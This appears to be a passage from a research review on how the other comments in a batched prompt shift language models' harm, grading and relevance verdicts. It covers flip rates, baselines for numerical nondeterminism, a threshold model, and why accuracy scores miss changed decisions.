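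The same pattern appears among relevance assessors, who score how well documents answer search queries so that engineers can test search engines. In *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013) varied the quality of the documents that people judged first. People who started with poor documents tended to give later ones higher scores. Relevance isn't harm, but the task resembles rating comments because each text gets one graded label. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) reports a version of this effect in language models.

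Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, tested whether saying yes to one case made people in three occupations less likely to say yes to the next.

| Decision-makers | Data | Change after a "yes" to the previous case |
|---|---|---|
| American asylum judges | 150,357 decisions by 357 judges | 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum |
| Indian loan officers, paid the same for good and bad approvals | An experiment with sessions of six real loan files | 8 points less likely to approve |
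| Baseball umpires | About 1.5 million pitches | 0.9 points less likely to call a strike |

The average effect on asylum judges is small. Chen and colleagues found a larger effect, 3.3 percentage points, in a narrower group of decisions. This group leaves out judges who grant or deny nearly everything, and includes only consecutive cases that a judge heard on the same day and that were either both started by the applicant or both started by the government. Judges granted asylum in only 29% of all cases, so even a few points matter to the applicant. Chen and colleagues estimate that about 1.6% of the decisions in the narrower group would have gone the other way without the effect.

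The asylum data are persuasive because each court assigns cases to judges at random and the judges take them in the order they arrive. A judge who has just granted asylum therefore has no reason to expect a weaker case next. The researchers can't tell which asylum decisions were correct, but they can check umpires' calls because cameras record where each ball passed. After allowing for the ball's position, they found that umpires still tended to err in the opposite direction from their previous call. The effect was ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of the strike zone than for obvious ones, which supports the expectation that judgments of borderline targets shift most.

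One weakness of the loan experiment is that nearly every session contained four good loans and two bad ones, so after a good loan the next was a little more likely to be bad. An officer who noticed this would have been right to alternate between approving and rejecting. However, the officers had not been told about the pattern, and those with more to gain from accuracy alternated less, when they should have alternated more if they had noticed it. Among officers with moderate approval rates, approving one loan made them 23 percentage points less likely to approve the next when their pay didn't depend on accuracy, but only 5 points less likely when it did.

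Money helped more here than with the dots. One possible reason is that a loan decision has a right answer, and an officer who wants the bonus can spend longer on the file to find it. Looking harder at a dot halfway between purple and blue doesn't help, because there is no definite point where blue begins.

### Avoiding streaks or comparing cases

Chen and colleagues think the main cause is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes is less likely than it really is. After two strong asylum cases, a judge may expect a weak one before opening the file, and this expectation influences a close decision. Contrast can lead to the same decision without any prior expectation, because the judge reads the next case and finds it weaker than the last.

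If judges contrast each case with the last, a very strong claim should hurt the next applicant more than one that barely succeeded, whereas if they avoid streaks, only the earlier approval should matter. In the asylum and loan data, the quality of the previous case did not help predict the next decision once the researchers controlled for the previous one. This favours streak avoidance, but the researchers measured quality imperfectly and accept that they can't rule out contrast.

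Longer sequences give another test. Compared with judges who had just denied two applicants, those who had granted two were 5.5 points less likely to grant the next, and those who had denied one and then granted one were 3.7 points less likely. Those who had granted one and then denied one showed no detectable difference. Chen and colleagues present this as support for the gambler's fallacy. But the gap between 5.5 and 3.7 could easily be due to chance, and if it is, the judges reacted only to the last case, as simple contrast predicts. The umpires' calls fit simple contrast less well because both of the last two calls clearly mattered, though umpires who compared each pitch with the last two could also produce that result.

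A moderator who avoids streaks would become more lenient after removing three comments in a row, whether the comments were mild insults or death threats. A moderator who compares each comment with earlier ones would become more lenient only after the death threats. In Xie and Alanwar's terms, streak avoidance works through the verdict channel, while contrast can work through the text channel alone. An experiment that separates those channels in a language model would therefore also help to distinguish streak avoidance from contrast.

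### Does the harm look smaller, or only the number?

Someone who gives pocketing a tip a 6 on a mild list and a 4 on a severe list may think it equally wrong both times but keep the high numbers for worse acts, just as people call a mouse large and an elephant small without being confused about their sizes. Or the act may really seem less wrong beside a poisoning. Range-frequency theory predicts the rating in either case, so a good fit to its formula doesn't show which has happened.

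Asking people to choose a punishment or answer yes or no avoids a numbered scale, but still doesn't show whether they see the act itself as milder. After granting several claims in a row, an asylum judge can apply a stricter standard to the next case without seeing that case any differently. Prison terms are also a scale, and people who don't know the usual sentence for a crime may infer it from the cases they are shown.

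Lyu and colleagues measured separately how well people tell blue dots from purple ones and how ready they are to say "blue". Only the readiness to say "blue" changed much as blue dots became rare. This could reflect a change in how people answer or in what they see, since the dots would be as easy to tell apart as before if they all looked slightly bluer. The effect of feedback is better evidence for a change in answering. Being told the right answer can easily make someone more careful about saying "blue", but it is less obvious how it would make the dots look more purple.

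There is some evidence on the other side. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, people judged how similar colours were, and the researchers used these judgments to map the colours, with similar ones close together. The map differed between people who saw equal numbers from both categories and people who saw 90% from one category. A change in where people put the boundary of "blue" can't explain this, because they never had to decide whether a colour was blue. But the result concerns colour, and moral judgments may behave differently.

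A similar experiment with misdeeds would help. People could read a mild or a severe list, then say whether pocketing a tip is worse than an act on neither list, such as parking in a space for disabled drivers. If the two groups chose differently, a change in how people use numbers couldn't explain it. If they chose alike, the result would be less clear, because a severe list might make both acts seem milder by the same amount.

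Knowing whether judges' use of the scale or their perception of the act has shifted helps the person who designs the system, though not the person whose comment is removed. If only the use of the scale has shifted, giving judges a fixed example for each rating should largely correct it. If a threat actually seems less harmful after worse ones, a judge might read the examples correctly and still misjudge the threat.

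## How can the influence of neighbours be measured, and why does accuracy miss it?

Unlike a human judge, a language model has no memory of a comment it rated in an earlier prompt, so researchers can have it rate the same comment repeatedly among different neighbours and count how often the decision changes.

### The flip rate

Xie and Alanwar shuffled 2,000 comments and split them into 80 batches of 25. They did this three times. The flip rate between two of these random batchings is the share of comments that the model flags in one and leaves up in the other. It requires no human labels because it compares the model's decisions only with each other.

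Suppose the model would flag a comment in a share p of all possible batches. The comment flips if the model flags it the first time and not the second, which has probability p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so the chance of a flip is 2p(1 − p). If p is 0.3, the chance is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, or 42%. The chance is highest, at 50%, when p is 0.5, and it is zero when the model always or never flags the comment.

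The flip rate for a whole set of comments is the average of these chances, and very different situations can produce the same average. A flip rate of 12.6% could mean that 30% of the comments have a p of 0.3 and the rest never change, or that for each comment the model departs from its usual decision about 7% of the time. Distinguishing these cases requires more than two batchings.

The flip rate also doesn't measure the direction of changes, so *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) reports a second number, the net shift. In moderation, this would be the share of comments that gain a flag minus the share that lose one. If 10% gain a flag and another 10% lose theirs, the flip rate is 20% and the net shift is zero.

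Comparing batched decisions with single-item decisions picks up any systematic difference between the two, as well as the variation from one batch to another. For the earlier comment with a p of 0.3, the decision in a random batch differs from the single-item decision 30% of the time if the model leaves the comment up when it stands alone, and 70% of the time if the model flags it.

### Baselines

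A model may change its decision after any change to the prompt, even a trivial one. To measure how often this happens, Xie and Alanwar kept the batches the same and changed something that shouldn't matter. The table gives the range across their five main models on comments and pupils' answers.

| Baseline | What changes | Decisions that flip |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed keys | The item labels, from "c0" to "m0" and so on | 1.6–6.0% |
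| Reworded instruction | The request, with the same meaning | 4.2–8.4% |
| Numerical noise | The computer processes the prompts one at a time instead of several together | 0.5–2.1% |

They attribute only the flips above the largest of these baselines to the batch. Randomly regrouping the requests into new batches flipped 11 to 22% of the same models' decisions, so the baselines explain some of the flips but not most.

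Results can be badly misleading without baselines. In an earlier test with a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, batching changed 24.0% of the decisions about comments, but renaming the label of a comment judged alone changed 24.2%. The model was so unstable that nobody could attribute the changes under batching to the neighbours in particular.

One baseline can't replace the others either. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports that a language model judge gave the same outcome label 93 to 97% of the time when run twice with an identical prompt (a kappa of 0.91 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Rewording the prompt lowered kappa to 0.68. Replacing the verdict names with neutral codes lowered it to 0.57, even though the definitions stayed the same, so the names evidently influenced the judge. Rewording therefore doesn't measure only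 noise, because it may slightly change how the model interprets the scale. Using the largest baseline is a cautious choice.

### Where numerical noise comes from

When the setting called temperature is 0, a model always writes the most probable next token. Even then, the same prompt often gets different answers, because computers round numbers as they add them.

A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different results for the sum of 1000, 4 and 4, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

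The order can depend on how busy the server is. A server usually processes requests from several users together, and the number of requests affects how the chip divides up its sums. Engineers call this group of requests a batch too, but each request remains a separate prompt, and the model can't read one while answering another. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies the varying size of these batches as the main reason the same request gets different answers at temperature 0.

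The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The lab then rewrote the programs that do the sums so that they add in the same order however many requests arrive together. With these batch-invariant programs, all 1,000 answers were the same. The new programs were slower, though. In a separate test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

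Rounding matters when two tokens are almost equally probable. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model gave "know" a 49.75% probability of being the next word and "have" 43.91%. On a different computer setup, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. A harm rating is a single digit, so rounding can change it only if two digits are close in probability. A model that reasons at length before it answers produces many more tokens that rounding could change. In the paper, calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all of the variation.

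Refusals are affected too, though rarely. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) varied how many requests a server handled together and found that between 0 and 2.39% of safety labels flipped, depending on which of 15 small models was running. The true rates may be lower. In an initial study of three models, a reviewer read 63 apparent flips and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour, about 0.16% of all the cases. Most of the others were errors by the automatic scorer, for instance when a model refused both times in different words. Studies that measure flips in refusals therefore need to check the scorer's labels.

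Repeated runs can differ much more with commercial models. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) asked seven models, each through two services, whether documents met a requirement. Suzuki sent each of 70 prompts five times in one day, unchanged.

| Model and service | Chance that two identical requests get different labels |
|---|---|
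| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 8.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 13.7% |

Eight of the 14 combinations of model and service did not accept a temperature of 0, so some of this variation comes from deliberate randomness rather than rounding. The task also differs from rating comments. Even so, 13.7% is within the range of flip rates that Xie and Alanwar found between random batchings of open models. A researcher who ran a commercial model once on each of two batchings could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the neighbours. Repeating identical prompts guards against this mistake, preferably over several days, because Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled each prompt consistently all day but had changed one or two labels by the next.

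Results can also differ between types of chip. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), this can happen even with batch-invariant programs, which remove the variation on one type of chip. When Xie and Alanwar repeated the same batches on another chip, 0.4 to 2.8% of decisions changed.

### Separating order, slot and membership

A new random batching changes a comment's neighbours (its membership), their order and its own slot all at once. To separate these, Xie and Alanwar also built batches that change only some of the three. These are the results for one model, Qwen3-8B, on comments:

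| What changes for the comment | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| The order of its neighbours | 9.3% |
| The order and its slot | 12.8% |
| The order and the neighbours themselves | 13.0% |
| All three | 14.9% |

No experiment can change membership alone, because new neighbours also come in a new order, so we estimate its effect by subtraction. Changing membership, order and slot together gives 14.9%, while changing only order and slot gives 12.8%, so membership adds 2.1 points. Changing only membership and order gives 13.0%, so the slot adds 1.9 points. Order alone accounts for 9.3 points. The remaining 1.6 points come from combinations of these factors, such as when a late slot matters more among some neighbours than among others.

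The figure for order is a little too low because Xie and Alanwar measured it in only five slots, and one of them was the first, where decisions are unusually stable. Across their five main models, reordering the neighbours changed 4.0% of decisions in the first slot and 9.9 to 11.8% in the other four, probably because the model has not yet written any ratings when it rates the first comment, so the verdict channel can't affect that decision. After they corrected for this, order accounted for 69% of Qwen3-8B's flips instead of 62%. Across the five models and both tasks, order accounted for 62 to 80% of flips, and membership for at most 14%. The order figure also includes numerical noise, because rounding changes with every run.

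Much of the effect therefore can't be ordinary assimilation or contrast with the batch as a whole. Range-frequency theory can't explain that part either, because its formula ignores order. But a random batch of 25 comments usually contains a fairly typical mix, so we can't infer from the small share for membership what would happen if all 24 neighbours were death threats.

### The threshold model

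Flip rates are hard to compare across tasks because they depend on how many comments score close to the decision threshold. Xie and Alanwar therefore use a simple model of how decisions are made. Each comment has an average score, the context moves that score up or down by a random amount, and the language model flags the comment if the result is above the threshold.

Scores vary partly because comments differ and partly because contexts differ. Let D be the share of the total variance that comes from the context. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a comment's scores in two random batches have a correlation of 1 − D. When the threshold is at the median, so that the model flags half of all comments, the flip rate is

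arccos(1 − D) / π

where arccos gives an angle in radians. The formula has a geometric meaning. Two scores with a correlation of 1 − D are like two arrows from the same point, separated by an angle of arccos(1 − D). If someone draws a line through that point in a random direction, the chance that it passes between the arrows is the angle divided by π.

For D = 0.01, arccos(0.99) is about 0.1415, and dividing by π gives 0.045, so 4.5% of decisions flip. For D = 0.10, arccos(0.90) is about 0.451, and dividing by π gives 0.144, so 14.4% flip.

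| Share of variance from the context (D) | Flip rate at the median |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.4% |
| 0.01 | 4.5% |
| 0.05 | 10.1% |
| 0.10 | 14.4% |
| 0.20 | 20.5% |

Flips grow roughly with the square root of D, so ten times as much variance from the context produces only about three times as many flips. The typical distance that the context moves a score is the square root of the variance it causes. When D is 0.01, that distance is a tenth of the overall standard deviation of the scores. The comments that flip are mostly those within about that distance of the threshold, and doubling the distance roughly doubles their number.

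A context that hardly affects the scores can therefore change many decisions. Making flips rare also requires a large reduction in the context's influence, because halving the flip rate means cutting D to about a quarter. This is one reason majority votes over reordered batches remove flips slowly.

When the model flags few comments, fewer comments lie near the threshold, so the overall flip rate falls, but a larger share of the flagged comments lose their flag. If the model flags 10% of comments and D is 0.01, about 2% of all decisions flip between two batchings. Half of those flips are comments that lose their flag, which is 1% of all comments and a tenth of the flagged ones. With the same D and the threshold at the median score, 4.5% of the flagged comments lose their flag.

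The square root is also why membership looks less important when we count flips. Once order and slot have shifted the scores, the extra variance from new neighbours adds few flips. In a later experiment that put every batch in nine different orders, membership accounted for 11 to 22% of the variance from the context.

In the model, the context moves every comment's score by the same typical amount, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Xie and Alanwar tested the model on results they had not used to fit it. For example, its predictions of the share of items that would get at least one differing decision in six batches were off by an average of 0.4 percentage points. It did worse with more batches, underestimating this share by 1.8 points over fifteen. Xie and Alanwar suggest that the context affects some items more than others.

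The single-score model also fits badly because D changes with the threshold. If one score lay behind all the ratings, D would be the same at every threshold. For Qwen3-8B on comments, D is 0.12 when flagging starts at level 2 and 0.26 when it starts at level 3. On restaurant and shop reviews, which the language models rated from one to five stars, D varies by a factor of 3.2 to 5.2 between thresholds. A value of D therefore describes a language model on one task with one threshold, and is not a general measure of how easily neighbours sway it. The flip rates and the subtraction for Qwen3-8B don't depend on the single-score model, so its poor fit doesn't affect them.

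### Why accuracy misses the flips

Researchers usually test batching by checking whether accuracy falls. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs by classifying one text*, had eight commercial models label 3,962 tweets that experts had already labelled. For six models, accuracy fell by less than 2 points when each prompt contained 100 tweets instead of one. Pipal and colleagues conclude that batches of 25 to 100 are safe for most current models. However, they shuffled the tweets only once and did not report how many individual labels changed.

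Accuracy can stay the same while many decisions change. If two yes-or-no decisions about a comment differ, exactly one of them is wrong. Let eA be the share of wrong decisions in one condition, eB the share in the other, and eAB the share of comments that both get wrong. Then

flip rate = eA + eB − 2eAB

Suppose the model makes errors on 20% of comments in each of two batchings:

| Comments wrong in both batchings | Flip rate |
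|---|---|
| 20% | 0% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 0% | 40% |

Accuracy is 80% in every row. Similarly, a fall in accuracy from 85% to 84% is compatible with any flip rate from 1% to 31%. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the total, so a researcher who only wants to know what share of tweets concern a topic may not mind them, but they still affect the people whose comments a platform removes.

An overall score can improve even when most of the changed decisions become wrong. Hida and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B decide which of 2,048 studies belonged in a literature review, first one at a time and then in batches of 20. Batching raised the F2 score from 0.37 to 0.46, although 85 decisions became wrong and only 29 became right. F2 penalises a missed study more than an unnecessary one, and batching led the model to include more studies. That may be acceptable in a literature review, but in moderation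 it would mean removing many harmless comments to catch a few more harmful ones.

Xie and Alanwar measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful comment gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Batching the items changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010. Their threshold model may explain why the change was so small. In the model, the loss in AUROC grows in proportion to the context's share of the variance, while the number of decisions that flip grows with the square root of that share. If AUROC starts at 0.80 and the context supplies 10% of the variance among comments with the same label, AUROC falls only to about 0.79, but up to 14% of the decisions about those comments flip.

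Very high accuracy limits how many decisions neighbours can change. If the model gets only 2% of comments wrong in each of two batchings, at most 4% of its decisions can differ between them. In Xie and Alanwar's harm and grading tasks, the error rates were 20 to 38%, so even at the lowest rate, up to 40% of decisions could have differed.

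## How often does a harm verdict change when the batch changes?

Small open models change about one harm decision in seven when the same comments are regrouped into new random batches. Xie and Alanwar took 2,000 comments from Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments that people have rated for hate. The prompt described the harm scale and where the comments came from, but gave no worked examples. The five main models have 4 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the four larger ones added later have 14 to 32 billion.

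| Model | Decisions that flip in a new random batch | Largest baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% | 6.2% |
| Gemma-4 (small version) | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Granite | 15.7% | 5.9% |
| GLM-4 (small version) | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4% | 2.6% |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1% | 3.2% |

For the five smaller models, these rates mean that 260 to 324 of the 2,000 comments got a different decision. Renaming the labels or rewording the instruction changed at most 88 to 130 decisions. The ratings changed more often, for 28 to 39% of comments, but more than half of those changes did not cross the decision threshold.

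Larger models may change their verdicts slightly less often. The large versions of Gemma-4 and GLM-4 changed fewer decisions than the small ones, but Qwen3-32B changed more than Qwen3-4B. The larger models also ran on different chips, and only Qwen3 was tested at more than two sizes, so Xie and Alanwar don't claim a trend.

### Easy items and confident models

Star ratings were much steadier. When the five main models guessed how many stars a customer had given a restaurant or shop, a new batch changed the rating of 16 to 21% of reviews. But it changed only 2.9 to 3.9% of the decisions about whether a review had at least four stars, compared with 1.3 to 2.2% for the largest baseline. About four-fifths of the changed ratings moved by one star without crossing the four-star threshold.

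One reason is that few reviews leave much doubt. The models' ratings separated good reviews from bad ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 for harm and grading. Context also affected the star ratings less, accounting for less than 1% of the variance in the threshold model, compared with 6 to 24% for harm and grading. Before running the experiment, Xie and Alanwar decided they would call the problem general only if each new task showed a set minimum effect. Only grading did, so they limit their conclusion to ambiguous judgments.

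Some decisions flip even when the model is sure of them, so a platform can't catch every unstable decision by sending only the unsure ones to a human reviewer. Xie and Alanwar counted a model as sure if, judging the item alone, it gave a flag (or, in grading, a "correct") a probability below 10% or above 90%. Across harm and grading, 14 to 38% of the unsure decisions flipped between two random batches, as did 6 to 21% of the sure ones. In one case the model was unsure about only 2.4% of the items. Even if all of those had flipped, reviewing them would have caught less than a quarter of the changed decisions.

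### Order, slot and membership

The order of the neighbours caused most of the harm-task flips in each of the five main models, including Qwen3-8B. The table gives each model's share.

| Model | Order of the neighbours | Slot | Membership | Slot and membership combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 80% | 5% | 6% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 12% | 14% | 4% |
| Gemma-4 | 69% | 17% | 8% | 6% |
| Granite | 73% | 14% | 14% | −1% |
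| GLM-4 | 80% | 14% | 0% | 7% |

The true shares can't be negative, so the −1% for Granite reflects sampling error. The shares for membership are also rough. Xie and Alanwar set a threshold for the membership effect in advance, and the models reached it on the planned measure. But that measure gave far too much weight to the first slot, where verdicts are unusually stable. With the weights corrected, the result is borderline.

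Xie and Alanwar's later experiment, which used nine orders of each batch, answers the question better. They detected a small effect of batch membership in every model on both tasks. Moving an item to a batch with different neighbours changed the decision only about 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points more often than reshuffling its original batch. A platform that always kept the same 25 comments together would therefore still see most of the flips if it shuffled them.

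### Larger batches

Using smaller batches helps only somewhat, because going from one item to five evidently matters more than going from five to fifty. With five items in each prompt, 9 to 16% of decisions on harm and grading differed from single-item grading. With fifty, 12 to 23% did.

An older study found a much larger effect of batch size. Matter, Schirmer and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the increase of violent speech in Incel communities*, had GPT-4 label posts from a forum for "involuntary celibates", men who say they can't find a sexual partner. Two people had already labelled about 3,000 of the posts. The study's preprint, *Close to Human-Level Agreement* (2024), gives the shares for each batch size:

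| Posts in each prompt | Not violent | Explicitly violent | Implicitly violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 28% | 14% |
| 20 | 62% | 26% | 12% |
| 50 | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| 100 | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| 200 | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Average of the two people | 70% | 22% | 7% |

GPT-4 found violence in 42% of the posts at the smallest batch size and in 18% of the same posts at the largest, where it found almost no implicit violence, such as a coded reference to a past attack. Agreement between its verdicts with 10 and with 200 posts per prompt (a kappa of 0.46) was lower than agreement between the two human annotators (0.69).

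Matter and colleagues treated batch size as a setting to tune and chose 50 because it gave totals closest to those of the human coders. Even at that size, GPT-4 agreed with each coder less than the coders agreed with each other. Nobody knows why larger batches made GPT-4 less sensitive, so the best size for this forum might be wrong for another. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and the effect may be smaller in current models.

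### How much gets flagged

Xie and Alanwar kept the batch size at 25 in their main experiment, and some models still flagged far fewer comments in batches than alone. The table leaves out Qwen3-8B, which flagged about the same share either way in an earlier sample.

| Model | Flagged alone | Flagged in batches | AUROC alone | AUROC in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 60% | 0.781 | 0.777 |
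| Gemma-4 | 49% | 31% | 0.827 | 0.835 |
| Granite | 59% | 43% | 0.824 | 0.834 |
| GLM-4 | 48% | 48% | 0.805 | 0.772 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% | 61% | 0.793 | 0.804 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 50% | 0.760 | 0.815 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 54% | 45% | 0.837 | 0.869 |
| GLM-4-32B | 66% | 49% | 0.800 | 0.857 |

Gemma-4 flagged about 360 fewer of the 2,000 comments when they were batched, yet its AUROC barely changed. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks comments, so it can stay the same when every rating drops by a similar amount, even if many comments fall below the threshold.

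Gemma-4's batched decisions differed from its single-item decisions for 19.7% of comments. The share it flagged fell by 18 points, so roughly 19% of comments must have lost a flag and only about 1% gained one. GLM-4's decisions differed for 16.1% of comments, but the share it flagged stayed at 48%, so about 8% lost a flag and about 8% gained one. A platform would notice that it was removing fewer comments with Gemma-4, but it would not notice GLM-4's changes because the number removed would stay about the same.

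Batching can also move models in opposite directions on the same comments. Annotators judged that 654 comments in the earlier sample targeted people because of their race. Gemma-4 flagged 58% of these comments alone and 35% in batches, while GLM-4 flagged 49% alone and 55% in batches. Whether batching gives the people targeted more or less protection seems to depend on the model, though Xie and Alanwar give no margins of error for these figures.

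The single-item verdict is not always the right one. Xie and Alanwar had each of the five main models judge every item in fifteen random batches. Where the majority of those verdicts differed from the single-item verdict, the majority matched the human label more often than the single-item verdict did in four of the ten combinations of model and task. The human labels can't be used to determine exactly how many comments a model should flag, because they mark hate speech, while the models were also supposed to flag personal insults.

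### Chinese comments and scientific abstracts

Xie and Alanwar first noticed the problem in a moderation system for comments on Chinese videos. The system uses Jev 1.13, a closed model, and puts 16 comments in each request. They tested it on two public collections of Chinese comments, COLD and ToxiCN.

| What changes | Decisions that flip, COLD | Decisions that flip, ToxiCN |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same batches run twice) | 1.7% | 1.5% |
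| The wording of the instructions | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| The grouping, by topic instead of file order | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| One comment per request instead of 16 | 9.2% | 10.7% |

AUROC was only 0.018 and 0.004 lower in batches, so the overall pattern matches the English results. But the evidence that neighbours matter more than trivial changes is weaker here, because regrouping the comments flipped only 0.9 and 1.6 percentage points more decisions than rewording the instructions did.

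Unlike the English experiment, the Chinese system rules out earlier verdicts as the cause of the flips, because Jev judges each comment separately against the shared text instead of writing one long list of ratings. The model also doesn't seem to be losing track of which comment it is judging. In a related test, the effect remained even when Xie and Alanwar checked that the model could copy the target word for word. They have not released the data from the Chinese system, so others can't check the figures.

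Hida and colleagues found similar changes when models screened studies for five software engineering reviews in batches of 20. Batching changed between 5.6 and 26.7% of decisions by Llama 3.3 70B, depending on the review, and between 1.3 and 14.0% of those by GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model. The direction also varied:

| Share of studies that belong in the review | Change in share included, Llama | Change in share included, GPT-5-mini |
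|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 points | −0.7 points |
| 3.5% | +4.3 points | +0.6 points |
| 10.5% | +3.5 points | −0.3 points |
| 17.4% | +10.5 points | +6.0 points |
| 53.0% | −25.3 points | −11.0 points |

In the last review, Llama's decision changed for 80 of the 300 studies. Judging from the figures, it excluded about 78 studies that it had included when it read them alone, and added only about 2.

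Hida and colleagues suggest that a model reading 20 studies together may drift towards including a moderate share of them, whatever the right share is. If the same happened in content moderation, a platform with few harmful comments would remove too many comments. But only one of the reviews was balanced, and the harm results don't fit the idea well. Gemma-4 and GLM-4 flagged almost the same share of comments when judging them one at a time, yet only Gemma-4's share fell in batches.

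Telling the model the true share of relevant studies did not prevent the drift. When Hida and colleagues added this information to Llama's batched prompts, none of its 6,642 decisions changed. This also suggests that Llama's batched decisions did not vary randomly between runs. However, the batched and single-item prompts were structured differently, which may explain some of the flips between them.

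### The case for batching

Batching saves a lot of money, and some studies would not be affordable without it. Matter and colleagues' instructions took about 500 tokens and an average post about 50, so fifty posts would use 27,500 input tokens if sent separately and 3,000 in one batch. Pipal and colleagues give the example of answering four questions about each of 100,000 tweets. Asking one question about one tweet at a time would take 400,000 requests. Putting 25 tweets and all four questions in each prompt reduces that to 4,000 and cuts the cost with a mid-priced model from about $337 to less than $50.

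Pipal and colleagues also found that accuracy fell little as long as the batches were not too large. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even with 1,000 tweets in a prompt, but two small OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points at that size. On one task, sorting tweets by topic, several models became more accurate in larger batches. Pipal and colleagues suggest that seeing many tweets together may help a model tell where one category ends and the next begins, in which case some dependence on neighbours is useful.

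*Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) offers weaker support. It reports that, in more than half of the prompt designs tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were more accurate with some larger batch size than with one text at a time. But there were five batch sizes, so even if batch size had no effect, one of the four larger sizes would be the most accurate by chance in about four designs out of five.

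The small loss of accuracy is consistent with the large number of flips, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an accuracy score. Pipal and colleagues argue that batching introduces less error than the disagreement between their human coders, who differed on 6 to 21% of labels. But they are comparing a net change with a count of individual disagreements. The flip rate would be the right figure to compare, and they did not measure it. If their tweets behaved like Xie and Alanwar's comments, the flip rate would be 13 to 16%, and two batches would disagree about as often as two human coders do.

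The flip rate could well be lower for the tweets, because Pipal and colleagues used commercial models and gave them two worked examples for each label, which may make the categories clearer. For a researcher who only wants to know how common a topic is, the main danger is a shift in the total, like the one Matter and colleagues found. The researcher could detect such a shift by labelling a sample of texts both alone and in batches and comparing the totals.

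### Models and prompts still to test

The best evidence on harm verdicts comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, judging English comments under a single prompt design. With reworded instructions, a new random batch still changed 6 to 21% of decisions across harm and grading. But every version of the prompt required all the ratings at once in a fixed format, and a model that explained each verdict before giving the next might behave differently.

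None of these studies measured flips in harm verdicts from the leading commercial models of late 2026. GPT-5-mini changed fewer decisions than Llama in the screening study, and Gemma-4-31B had the lowest flip rate on harm, so stronger models may be steadier, though the Qwen3-32B results are a reason not to rely on that. Testing the leading models would be cheap because it needs no human labels and only 240 requests. These would cover grading 2,000 comments in batches of 25, regrouping them at random and grading them again, then repeating one of the two runs unchanged to measure ordinary variation.

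## Do neighbours pull a model's verdict towards them or push it away?

A verdict can move towards the neighbours (assimilation) or away from them (contrast), and flip rates don't show which. Experiments on language models have found both. One possible reason is that the neighbours' texts and the earlier verdicts have opposite effects, and most experiments change the two together.

### Relevance scores after good and bad passages

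The clearest evidence for contrast comes from models that judge search results. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) gave four models batches of passages and asked them to score each passage's relevance to a query, such as how long a flea's life cycle is, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (contains the exact answer). The targets were four or eight passages that human assessors had rated 2. The researchers put either highly relevant or irrelevant passages before the same targets, and did this 20 times for each of ten queries.

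The table shows how the targets scored after highly relevant passages, compared with their scores after irrelevant ones.

| Batch | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 passages, then 4 targets | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| 4 passages, then 8 targets | Lower | Lower | Lower | No clear difference |
| 8 passages, then 8 targets | Lower | Lower | Lower | Higher |

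Contrast was also fairly consistent across queries. In the shortest batches, each model showed it for eight or nine of the ten queries. None of the models showed it for a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, and GPT-4 showed the opposite effect for that query.

The reversal in the larger Llama model is weak evidence for assimilation. Its p-value was 0.049, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in twenty, and the table contains twelve comparisons. The safer conclusion is that contrast faded in that model as the batches grew.

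The cause of the contrast is also unclear. A model had read and scored the earlier passages before it scored the targets. It may have given the targets lower scores because they compared poorly with excellent passages, or because it was avoiding a long run of high scores. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue suspected a similar tendency in asylum judges.

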